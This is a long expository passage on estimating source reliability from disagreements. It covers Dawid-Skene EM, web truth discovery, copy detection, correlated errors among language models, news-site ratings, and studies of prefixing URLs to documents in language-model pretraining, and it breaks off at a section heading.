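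The provider can estimate how many wrong labels the detector missed by relabelling a random sample of the messages it did not flag. Suppose the detector flagged 500 of 10,000 messages, and 350 of those had wrong labels. If 11 of 400 randomly chosen unflagged messages also have wrong labels, there are about 260 errors among the 9,500 unflagged messages, and the detector has found a little over half of the total. Because the sample is small, the number it missed could be from about 150 to 460.

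That check still depends on the reviewers. If they mistake the shop's confirmations for phishing, as the users did, the sample will appear correctly labeled. Finding the error would require someone with other information, such as the shop's record of which messages it sent.

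## Estimating the reliability of sources from their disagreements

The mail provider could estimate its error rate by paying reviewers to check 400 messages. With thousands of labellers or millions of websites, nobody can check enough answers to rate each source separately. But when several sources have answered the same questions, how often they agree can indicate how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers.

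### Majority vote and the odds rule

The simplest way to combine sources is to accept the answer that most of them give. If five labellers each answer yes/no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer is right 94 per cent of the time.

A majority vote counts good and bad sources equally, so it can be less accurate than the best source alone. If one labeller has an accuracy of 0.9 and two have an accuracy of 0.6, the majority is right only 79 per cent of the time.

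If the accuracies are known, the odds rule gives each source the right weight. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the best labeller says yes and the other two say no. A labeller with accuracy 0.9 is nine times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. A labeller with accuracy 0.6 is only 0.4/0.6 times as likely to say no when the answer is yes as when it is no. If the three make their mistakes independently, these ratios multiply:

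odds for yes = (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

The probability of yes is therefore 0.8, even though the majority answered no. If one question in ten had the answer yes, the prior odds would be 1/9 instead of 1, and the final odds would be 4/9, a probability of 0.31.

Taking logarithms turns the rule into a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. A source with accuracy a, whether the true answer is yes or no, gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)), which is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6. Six sources with accuracy 0.6 are therefore needed to outvote one with accuracy 0.9. A source that answers by tossing a coin gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of its answer is usually right.

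### The Dawid-Skene method

The odds rule needs the accuracies, and estimating the accuracies seems to need the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way round this for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable. Their method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

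1. Use the current accuracies to calculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each source's accuracy, as the average probability that its answers were right.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. In the full version, each source has its own transition matrix instead of a single accuracy, so the method can allow for a labeller who rarely misses spam but often marks good mail as spam. The first step is then

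P(true = k | labels) ∝ (share of class k) × Π over sources of P(source's label | true = k)

and the second is

P(source records j | true = k) = Σ P(true = k) over examples it labelled j / Σ P(true = k) over all examples it labelled

The second step also updates the share of each class, using the average of its probabilities.

Suppose the three labellers above, A, B and C, answer 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes. If their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, all three would typically agree on 340 questions. A would disagree with both others on 180, and B and C would each disagree with both others on 240. The method uses only these counts and assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on both answers.

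| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability that A is right against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The first row scores each labeller against the majority, which makes B and C look much better than they are. By the sixth round, A's answer has become slightly more probable than theirs when A disagrees with B and C. The estimates then take hundreds of rounds to come close to the true accuracies, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of their algorithm as slow but sure.

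The information comes from how often each pair agrees. Two independent labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with accuracies a and b,

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which gives 2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose A agrees with B on 58 per cent of questions and with C on 58 per cent, while B and C agree on 52 per cent. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If a is A's accuracy, multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so 2a − 1 = 0.8 and a = 0.9. B and C agree barely more often than two coin tosses would, but each agrees with A more often. If the three sources make mistakes independently, this can happen only if A is the most accurate.

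### How the method reaches wrong answers

The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. These produce the same agreements with every answer reversed, so we can't tell the two solutions apart from the counts. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most sources are better than chance, but on a question that most people get wrong, it can lead to the reversed one.

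The problem is worse with two sources, because there is only one rate of agreement from which to estimate two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 58 per cent fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and also 0.7 and 0.7. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

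Even with enough sources, the procedure can stop at a solution that small changes don't improve, although a better one exists. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood at first when the original algorithm would converge or when the data determined a unique answer. Later methods, some of which use the answers of three sources at a time, come with proofs for certain conditions. With ten classes, each source's transition matrix contains 90 free numbers, which are hard to estimate from a small dataset. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) reports that this version often overfits. Using a single accuracy for each source is cruder but needs far less data.

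All of these calculations assume that a source behaves the same way throughout, that its answer depends on the example only through the true label, and that, once the true label is fixed, one source's mistakes don't make another's more likely. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out these conditions. A blurry photograph violates the last two, because every source is more likely to get it wrong. GLAD, an extension that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes for language models that label data, therefore gives each example its own difficulty. The probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the source's ability and β is how easy the example is. This allows for hard examples, on which answers are close to random, but not for misleading ones, on which most sources choose the same wrong answer.

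### Websites as sources

Truth discovery applies the same idea to conflicting claims from databases and websites. There are far more sources than in a labelling project, most cover only a few facts, and a question such as someone's birthplace has many possible wrong answers.

In a common model, a site with accuracy A states each of n wrong values with probability (1 − A)/n. Each site that states a value then multiplies that value's odds against any particular rival by nA/(1 − A). If there are ten possible wrong values, a site with accuracy 0.8 multiplies the odds by 40, compared with 4 on a yes/no question. Even a site with accuracy 0.3 multiplies them by 4.3, because independent sites seldom make the same mistake.

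In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied this approach to a large part of the web. They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, so stating few facts does not lower a site's accuracy. They used 16 automatic extraction programs to turn web pages into three-part statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

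These programs made far more mistakes than the websites. In the researchers' example, five programs read eight pages about Obama. Four pages give his nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't give it, but the programs extract each answer twelve times. A method that treats every extraction as a statement by the site would find a tie and attribute the programs' mistakes to the websites.

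Dong and colleagues therefore estimated separately whether the page contained the statement and whether the statement was true. If the programs that usually agree with others all find "USA" on a page, and only an unreliable program finds "Kenya", then "Kenya" is probably a reading error. The method estimates the reliability of the programs and the sites together, in alternating steps like those of Dawid and Skene.

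Many pages yield too few statements to judge, and the programs found only one on each of more than a billion pages. The researchers merged pages with fewer than five statements into larger units from the same site, and split units with more than 10,000 to save computing time.

They also tried two sets of starting values. One gave every site an accuracy of 0.8, and the other scored each site against Freebase, a large database of facts. The average squared error of the estimated probabilities was 0.105 with the uniform start and 0.054 with Freebase. The older method, which didn't separate the two kinds of mistake, had errors of 0.131 and 0.063. Starting from Freebase therefore reduced the error more than using the better model did, though the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of Freebase, since it also supplied many of the answers used for scoring.

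The researchers used 2.8 billion extracted statements to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Just over half of the sites scored above 0.8. The researchers then checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 had mostly trivial statements, such as a Hindi film site's statements that each film is in Hindi. The rest had extraction errors or statements unrelated to the site's subject, and none of the 15 failed because of false facts.

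A high score is thus good evidence that a site is accurate about the kinds of facts the programs can extract. It is weaker evidence about the site's other claims, since a site that copies birth dates correctly from an encyclopedia might still give bad medical advice.

### Trust that follows links

Search engines traditionally estimated a page's quality from the links that point to it. PageRank, the best-known method, gives a page a high score if other pages with high scores link to it. The score mostly measures popularity, and spammers can raise a page's score by creating thousands of pages that link to it.

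Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from a small set of sites that an expert had checked. They relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Each page passes on its trust to the pages it links to, divided equally among them:

trust(p) = α × Σ trust(q)/links(q) + (1 − α) × seed(p)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, links(q) is the number of links on page q, and seed(p) is positive only for the checked good pages. Since α is below 1, trust weakens with each link away from those pages. Dividing a page's trust by its number of links reflects the idea that someone who links to three pages has probably looked at them more carefully than someone who links to three hundred.

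Gyöngyi and colleagues report that, on a crawl of 31 million sites, fewer than 200 good seeds were enough to filter spam from a significant fraction of the web. Spammers can still exploit the method by posting links on a reputable but unmoderated message board, or by publishing something useful, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links from good sites.

TrustRank separates honest pages from spam but doesn't measure whether their statements are true. The Google researchers found that PageRank and their accuracy scores were almost unrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Only 20 of the 85 sites they judged trustworthy had a PageRank above 0.5. Content-based estimates can therefore find accurate sites that few people link to. Link-based estimates can still rate a site whose text contains no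 facts a program can extract, such as a collection of essays.

### Copied answers

Both kinds of estimate can go wrong by counting a copied answer as independent evidence. Suppose one source with accuracy 0.9 says yes and two with accuracy 0.8 say no. If all three are independent, the odds for yes are 9/(4 × 4), or 0.56, which is a probability of 0.36. If one of the two sources that said no copied the other, its answer adds no evidence, so the odds for yes are 9/4, which is a probability of 0.69.

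Copying also distorts the estimated accuracies. Suppose C copies every answer from B, and both still have an accuracy of 0.6. B and C then always agree, and each still agrees with A on 58 per cent of questions. Putting these rates into the earlier formula gives B and C an accuracy of 1 and A an accuracy of 0.58. The method would then accept B's answer every time, though A is much more accurate.

To find copying, one can look at the mistakes that sources share. Two good sources naturally give many of the same right answers, but independent sources should rarely give the same wrong answer if there are many to choose from. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this into a calculation in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Their formula for the odds that one source copies from the other is

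prior odds × [(1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)]^t × [(cn + ε − cε)/ε]^f × (1 − c)^d

where t is the number of shared true values, f the number of shared false values and d the number of differences. The error rate is ε, the number of possible false values is n, and c is the share of its values that a copier copies.

The main test used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, with a prior probability of 0.2 that two sources are dependent. With these values, each shared true value multiplies the odds of dependence by only 1.2, each difference multiplies them by 0.2, and each shared false value multiplies them by about 400. If two bookshops agree on eight correct author lists and differ on two others, the probability of copying is 4 per cent. If one of the eight shared lists is wrong, the probability rises to 93 per cent.

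This jump depends on wrong answers being spread evenly. If there is only one plausible mistake (n = 1), a shared false value multiplies the odds by 4.2 instead of 400, and the probability in the last example is only 13 per cent. Two websites that repeat the goldfish myth haven't necessarily copied from each other. Dong and colleagues describe an extension for uneven errors, which gives less weight to mistakes that many sources would make without copying.

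Detecting copying requires knowing which values are false, so the method cycles through estimating the true values, each source's accuracy and the probability of copying. It reduces a copier's vote but does not remove it, because a copier may add or check some values itself.

They tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops and compared the results with the authors on the covers of 100 books.

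| Method | Correct author lists (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79 |
| Allowing for copying, with equal accuracies | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, also counting similar lists as partial support | 89 |

Relying on large, well-known shops was not a good substitute for this analysis. A majority vote among only the shops that more than ten others seemed to copy got 58 per cent of the lists right.

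Weighting by accuracy can do worse than a plain majority vote when copying is common. This happened in simulations where four fifths of the sources were copiers, unless the method also looked for copying. Sources that seemed accurate because they agreed with their copiers gained weight, which made the copied values seem even more probable. An attacker can exploit this. Against 25 ordinary sources, four falsifiers could get one false value accepted if three of them mostly copied a source that was correct on everything else. Getting five false values accepted took more than 700 falsifiers.

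### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers who use language models as labellers often query several models and either take the majority answer or combine the answers with the Dawid-Skene method. The models can make the same mistakes without copying from each other, because they learned from much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another set, mostly with ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

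Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On the second set, after adjusting for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Both effects are small compared with the average pair's agreement, which was 30 points above chance. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

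Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct option, and the comparison will count their agreement as a shared mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes. It is less likely to explain the high agreement among weak models. Human labellers can also choose a tempting wrong option.

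A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single source when the sources share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. With errors this similar, adding more models of the same kind would help little.

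Weighting the votes by estimated accuracy could recover some of the difference if the estimates were good. But models that share mistakes agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, so the Dawid-Skene method overrates them, as it did with B and C. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the method when models have different patterns of error. Developers need to check this condition on a clean set.

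The same problem affects tests in which one model judges another's answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend using verified answers to measure this bias for each pair of judge and model.

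### Expert ratings of news sites

Much of what a news site publishes is hard to break into separate facts, so several organisations employ people to rate whole sites. Media Bias/Fact Check rates a site's political bias, its factual record on a five-level scale and its overall credibility. NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media publish their own ratings.

Agreement between services that rate websites should be interpreted as carefully as agreement between labellers. If two services independently check a site's claims and reach the same verdict, the second verdict adds evidence. If both mark the site down because it is unknown or has no named editor, they agree partly because they share a rule about what unreliable sites look like. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since one service may rate only factual accuracy while the other also counts political slant.

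Developers sometimes merge the services' ratings into one score. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) gave Media Bias/Fact Check a weight of 0.40, Ad Fontes 0.35 and NewsGuard 0.25. They chose these weights based on their view of each service's coverage and rigour, rather than estimating them from disagreements. They then fine-tuned a billion-parameter model to predict scores from text alone, and tested it on sources it had not seen in training.

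Most of the original texts had scores above 0.8, so the researchers made less reliable examples by replacing words with their opposites, altering numbers, shuffling words or adding spelling mistakes. They multiplied the text's score by a fixed factor for each kind of damage. For example, replacing words with their opposites reduced the score of a text from a site rated 0.9 to 0.36. The model's predictions accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in scores, but a model can do well on such data by recognising damaged text. A fluent false article has no shuffled words, and if it comes from a highly rated site, its training label is also high.

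Language models can also rate sites from what they learned in training. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the names of websites. Larger models often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with each other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but only about 0.50 with human experts' ratings. The models also tended to rate left-leaning sites more highly. Averaging the nine models' ratings would therefore mostly preserve whatever they share, including the political tilt.

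Eldifrawi and colleagues removed the sites' names and used their articles instead. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had a language model check each article's claims against web search results and look for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. A simple decision tree then combined the results for each site. Using only the factual checks, it matched Media Bias/Fact Check's factual rating for 90 per cent of sites, or 95 per cent when recent articles counted for more. That improvement rests on few sites, since the errors fell from nine to four. An earlier method that relied more on what the model had learned in training scored 85 per cent on the same data, and made most of its mistakes on new sites.

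These percentages measure agreement with one rating service, so reproducing the service's mistakes raises a model's score, as with the crowd's labels for tweets.

### One score for every subject

Using a single reliability score for a source means assuming that it is about as reliable on one subject as on another. Suppose a site is right about 95 of 100 facts on films and 10 of 20 on medicine. Its overall accuracy of 0.875 is too low for films and much too high for medicine.

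Most of the methods above allow a source to be rated separately on each subject. In Knowledge-Based Trust, the smallest unit rated could be one kind of fact on one page. *Topical TrustRank* starts from separate sets of trusted sites for different subjects, so that a medical site's trust can come from other medical sites. Sources also change over time, so Eldifrawi and colleagues gave an article from the latest year twice the weight of one from the year before.

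Narrower categories leave less data for each estimate. With only 20 medical facts, the site's accuracy of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. One compromise is to combine the site's record on a subject with its overall record, giving the overall record a limited weight. If the overall accuracy of 0.875 counts as much as 20 further facts, the estimate for medicine is (10 + 0.875 × 20)/40, or 0.69. As more medical facts come in, their share of the estimate grows. Merging small units, as the Google researchers did, is a cruder version of the same compromise.

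This works only if the categories are suitable. A site can be accurate about medicine in general but wrong about the one treatment it sells, and a single "medicine" category would hide that.

### When the raters are biased

Critics of site ratings argue that a trust score may pass on the politics of whoever assigned it. Methods in the Dawid-Skene tradition address this by treating the raters as sources too. If one rater regularly marks down conservative sites that the others rate highly, the pattern shows up in their disagreements, and an estimate that accounts for political leaning can correct for it.

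A bias that all the raters share produces no disagreement, so the method cannot distinguish it from the truth. Recruiting raters with different political views makes a shared bias less likely, though they may still share assumptions about, say, small local sites. Hiding the site's name from the rater removes the influence of its reputation, but an article's wording can still reveal its politics.

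It also helps to separate accuracy from slant. Media Bias/Fact Check uses both in its credibility rating, so a partisan site that gets its facts right can receive a lower rating than its accuracy would justify. The factual rating is more useful for deciding whether to believe a date or a vote count.

Independent checkers could test a service's factual ratings by taking a few hundred verifiable claims from left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same rating, removing the sites' names and checking how many claims from each group are true. If 95 per cent of the right-leaning sites' claims were true and 85 per cent of the left-leaning sites' claims were, the service would have been too generous to the left-leaning sites, too hard on the right-leaning ones, or both. The test would not show whether a site had ignored an important story, which often depends on what the checkers consider important.

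## Using the source of a text during language-model training

A developer who has rated the sites in a training corpus can drop the text from poor sources, keep it with the source's name attached, or rewrite it as a record of what somebody claimed.

Suppose the hundred documents on goldfish memory come from two sites. A chat forum supplied 70 of them, of which 68 give the answer "three seconds" and 2 give "months". A reference site supplied the other 30, of which 2 give "three seconds" and 28 give "months". A model that fits these frequencies gives the three-second myth a probability of 0.70. Without the forum posts, the probability falls to 2/30, or about 0.07. If each document begins with its site's address, the model can learn each site's frequencies separately, and give the myth 0.97 after the forum's address and 0.07 after the reference site's. But a user's question comes without an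 address, so the model has to average over the sites the text might have come from, which brings the probability back to 0.70.

By this arithmetic, attaching the source helps only if someone supplies a good source when asking the model a question, or if training does more than match frequencies. Experiments are needed to find out whether training does more than that.

### Dropping text from poor sources

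The usual argument for filtering is that a developer who can't afford to train on the whole web has to choose part of it, and the choice strongly affects how good the model is. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used collection, keeps only about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering also removes the myth from the forum without anyone having to know that it is a myth. But it removes everything else on the forum too, including things nobody wrote down elsewhere, and it leaves the two wrong pages on the reference site.

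Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the effect of filtering when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept from 2 to 50 per cent of the sample. They trained models of many sizes on each version, with repeated passes over the data, and compared the lowest loss the models could reach with each version on three other collections of text.

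The unfiltered sample was the worst choice when computing power was limited but the best when there was enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any of the five filtered versions, while a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on four of them.

This is partly because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and a large model soon has nothing more to learn from them. But the pattern held when the researchers increased the sample to 10 billion tokens and compared it with RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13 per cent. From the trend, they predict that an unfiltered pool of 240 trillion tokens could overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation (six operations per parameter per token), that is about 700 times what a trillion-parameter model would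 need for one pass over the whole pool. Limited compute therefore remains a reason for most developers to filter.

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added two kinds of nonsense text: random strings built from 10,000 invented words, and extra web pages with the words of each page in random order. Both made small models worse. With the 330-million-parameter model, the gap between adding random strings and using the sample alone was closing, and most mixtures with shuffled pages did better than the sample alone. The researchers attribute the benefit of shuffled pages to words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurring in the same document.

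None of this rubbish was plausible but false. Unlike a fluent page with the wrong birth year, a random string doesn't offer an answer that competes with the correct one, and a large model can easily distinguish it from other kinds of text. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text that looks like good text could do harm, but say they do not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl.

Consistent errors would barely change the average loss, though. Suppose false pages lower a model's probability for the correct year from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss on that token rises by log 3, or 1.1. If the year is one token in a page of 1,000, the average loss on the page rises by only about 0.001. A model could learn many such false facts before its average loss rose noticeably. The results are therefore good evidence that large models can tolerate noise, but weak evidence about consistent errors.

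### Useful facts among junk

Research on how much models can remember gives a stronger reason to care about poor text, at least when training is short. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for example, contains about 16 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

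The researchers then mixed the biographies the model was supposed to learn with junk, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. Each useful fact again appeared 100 times. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. In the worst case, a model with 100 million parameters that could have stored 100 million bits would store about 5 million.

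More repetition closed most of the gap. Compared with junk-free training at 100 exposures, capacity was still lower by a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. Junk that repeated facts about the same thousand people did no harm, presumably because the model learned those facts early and had little left to store.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting one special token in front of every useful biography helped almost as much as the extra repetition. The loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the model matched the junk-free result. The token had no meaning at first, but the model learned during training that the text after it was worth storing and the rest was not. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a web address in front of every document would have the same effect, without anyone having to label the good addresses.

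The junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, however. The token marked text whose facts recur. By this standard, a site that repeats a popular myth is also a useful source, because the myth recurs too.

### Putting the address before the text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea with real web pages. Metadata means information about a document, such as its address, date or author. Their method, MeCo, has two phases:

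1. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line, but the loss covers only the document, so training never asks the model to predict the address.
2. For the last 10 per cent, the documents have no address, and the model gets used to working without one.

The second phase was necessary. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 per cent on ten standard tests given without addresses, compared with 55.7 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way.

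A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained with both phases averaged 56.7 per cent after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the main reported saving is 33 per cent. The gains were smaller at other sizes, at 0.2 points for a model of 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models of 3 and 8 billion.

These results come from single runs. Gao and colleagues estimate the random variation in the average at about 0.1 points, but they repeated only the last tenth of an ordinary run with different data, which probably understates the variation. Adding addresses also didn't improve perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, which was 13.3 with addresses and 13.2 without.

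Adding an address to the prompt can also steer a trained model's answers. On a test of common-sense knowledge with no worked examples in the prompt, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 per cent without an address, 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 per cent with that of a trivia site. The goldfish calculation predicts this pattern. The model learned how writing differs between sites, and the address determines which site's writing it imitates.

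### Why scrambled addresses worked as well

Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, using the same string each time for the same site. The average score was again 56.7. A sign that certain documents belong together is therefore enough, and the model doesn't need to know Wikipedia's reputation or notice that an address ends in ".edu".

The benefit seems to depend on how finely the label divides the documents. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", reduced the score to 56.2. Naming only the most common 2 per cent of sites and labelling the rest "unknown" gave 56.3, so part of the benefit comes from naming the less common sites. Using short topic descriptions written by another language model gave 56.6, nearly as high as using addresses.

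Gao and colleagues offer two explanations but can't tell which is right. The model may learn which groups are useful and then learn more from those, as it seemed to do with the special token. Or the labels may just help it organise a very mixed collection, without any estimate of quality. Scrambling the addresses doesn't settle this, because a model trained on thousands of documents labelled with the same random string could still infer their quality. The scrambling result does show that a developer can try the method without rating any sites.

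### What later studies found

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put the full URL before 90 per cent of the documents and mixed in the other 10 per cent, without URLs, throughout training instead of saving them for the end. On nine tests with five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion.

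The advantage almost disappeared without the worked examples. The model trained with addresses averaged 46.9 per cent without them and 47.8 per cent with them, while ordinary training averaged 46.7 per cent in both cases.

Fan and colleagues also tried a quality score from 0 to 5 in place of the address, but it didn't speed up training, and adding it to the address removed the address's benefit. Labels for topic and format didn't speed up training either, though they were good for steering the model's output. The score measures how educational a page looks, not how accurate it is. The pages had also already passed a filter for educational value, so their scores must have varied less than they would on the open web. A reliability score might do better, but these experiments provide no evidence that one number per document can replace knowing which site it came from.

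Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. In their tests with worked examples, it scored 46.7 per cent, the same as ordinary training. They mention differences in the data, models and test software as possible reasons. The two studies also disagree about topics, perhaps because Gao and colleagues used free descriptions of a few words, while Fan and colleagues used a fixed scheme of 576 combinations. Both groups' results support the claim that addresses speed up training, but the best way to use them remains uncertain.

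*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why worked examples matter. The researchers trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels of rules, with two versions at each level, making 32 combinations. The metadata gave the version used at none, one, three or all five of the levels. In every case, half of the training strings and all of the test prompts had no metadata. The table shows the percentage of the model's completions that were grammatical.

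| Levels revealed in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

To continue a string correctly, a model without metadata has to work out from the prompt which rules apply. A model that is often given this information during training learns to infer it less well, and fails when the prompt contains too little information. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to read the rules from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, accuracy was close to chance for models trained with three or five levels of metadata. With longer prompts, most of the difference between models disappeared.

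The result fits what Fan and colleagues saw, although an artificial grammar is very different from English and the scores for short prompts varied a lot. Five worked examples give the model a good deal of information about what kind of text it is in, but most people ask a bare question, such as "How long is a goldfish's memory?", which gives it very little.

### Did any of this make models more truthful?

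Only Gao and colleagues measured anything close to truthfulness. One of their ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Their main text gives the TruthfulQA scores for the 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM, and the appendix gives the scores for the other model sizes and collections of text.

| Model size (parameters) | Corpus | Ordinary training (%) | With addresses (%) |
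|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The score rose on all three collections of web text at 1.6 billion parameters and fell at every other size. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The exception is the gain on C4, the least carefully filtered of the three collections, but I would not rely much on it because it comes from one run.

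A higher score on this test doesn't always mean a better-informed model. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.1 per cent after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 per cent after 160 billion, while its average over all ten tests rose by 7 points. It was presumably learning popular misconceptions along with everything else. The model trained with addresses throughout scored 41.0 per cent, although its average over the ten tests was by far the lowest.

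Putting an invented web address, www.factcheckfun.com, before the questions raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5 to 40.1. It also raised the ordinary model's score from 35.2 to 37.1, so the improvement can't be attributed to training with addresses.

The other studies did not test truthfulness. Fan and colleagues did not include TruthfulQA among their nine benchmarks, the study of grammatical strings used text that is neither true nor false, and Allen-Zhu and Li tested recall. It is an open question whether metadata conditioning makes a language model repeat fewer falsehoods.

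### Learning which of two sources to follow

Two fine-tuning experiments examined trust more directly. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched one of the two accounts. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched the TechNews account.

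The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. For these it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

| How often the other texts agreed with TechNews (%) | How often the model repeated TechNews (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 90 | 100 |
| 75 | 92 |
| 50 | 60 |

The model had evidently learned which outlet to follow and applied this to chatbots for which nothing else favoured either outlet. A system that always gives its more probable answer will follow the better source nearly every time once it has learned which source is better, so the increase from 75 to 92 per cent doesn't mean that the model overrated TechNews.

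This result agrees with the earlier experiment on made-up newspapers, in which models favoured the group that other texts had supported. But in this test, Berglund and colleagues measured only whether the model could recall the right description. When they tried to get the model to act as the more reliable outlet had described, the results were inconclusive.

It is also unclear when the trust has its effect. The model may learn both reports equally well and choose between them when it answers, or it may learn less from the poor source during training. The results fit either explanation because the model received all the data together.

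### Two random tags

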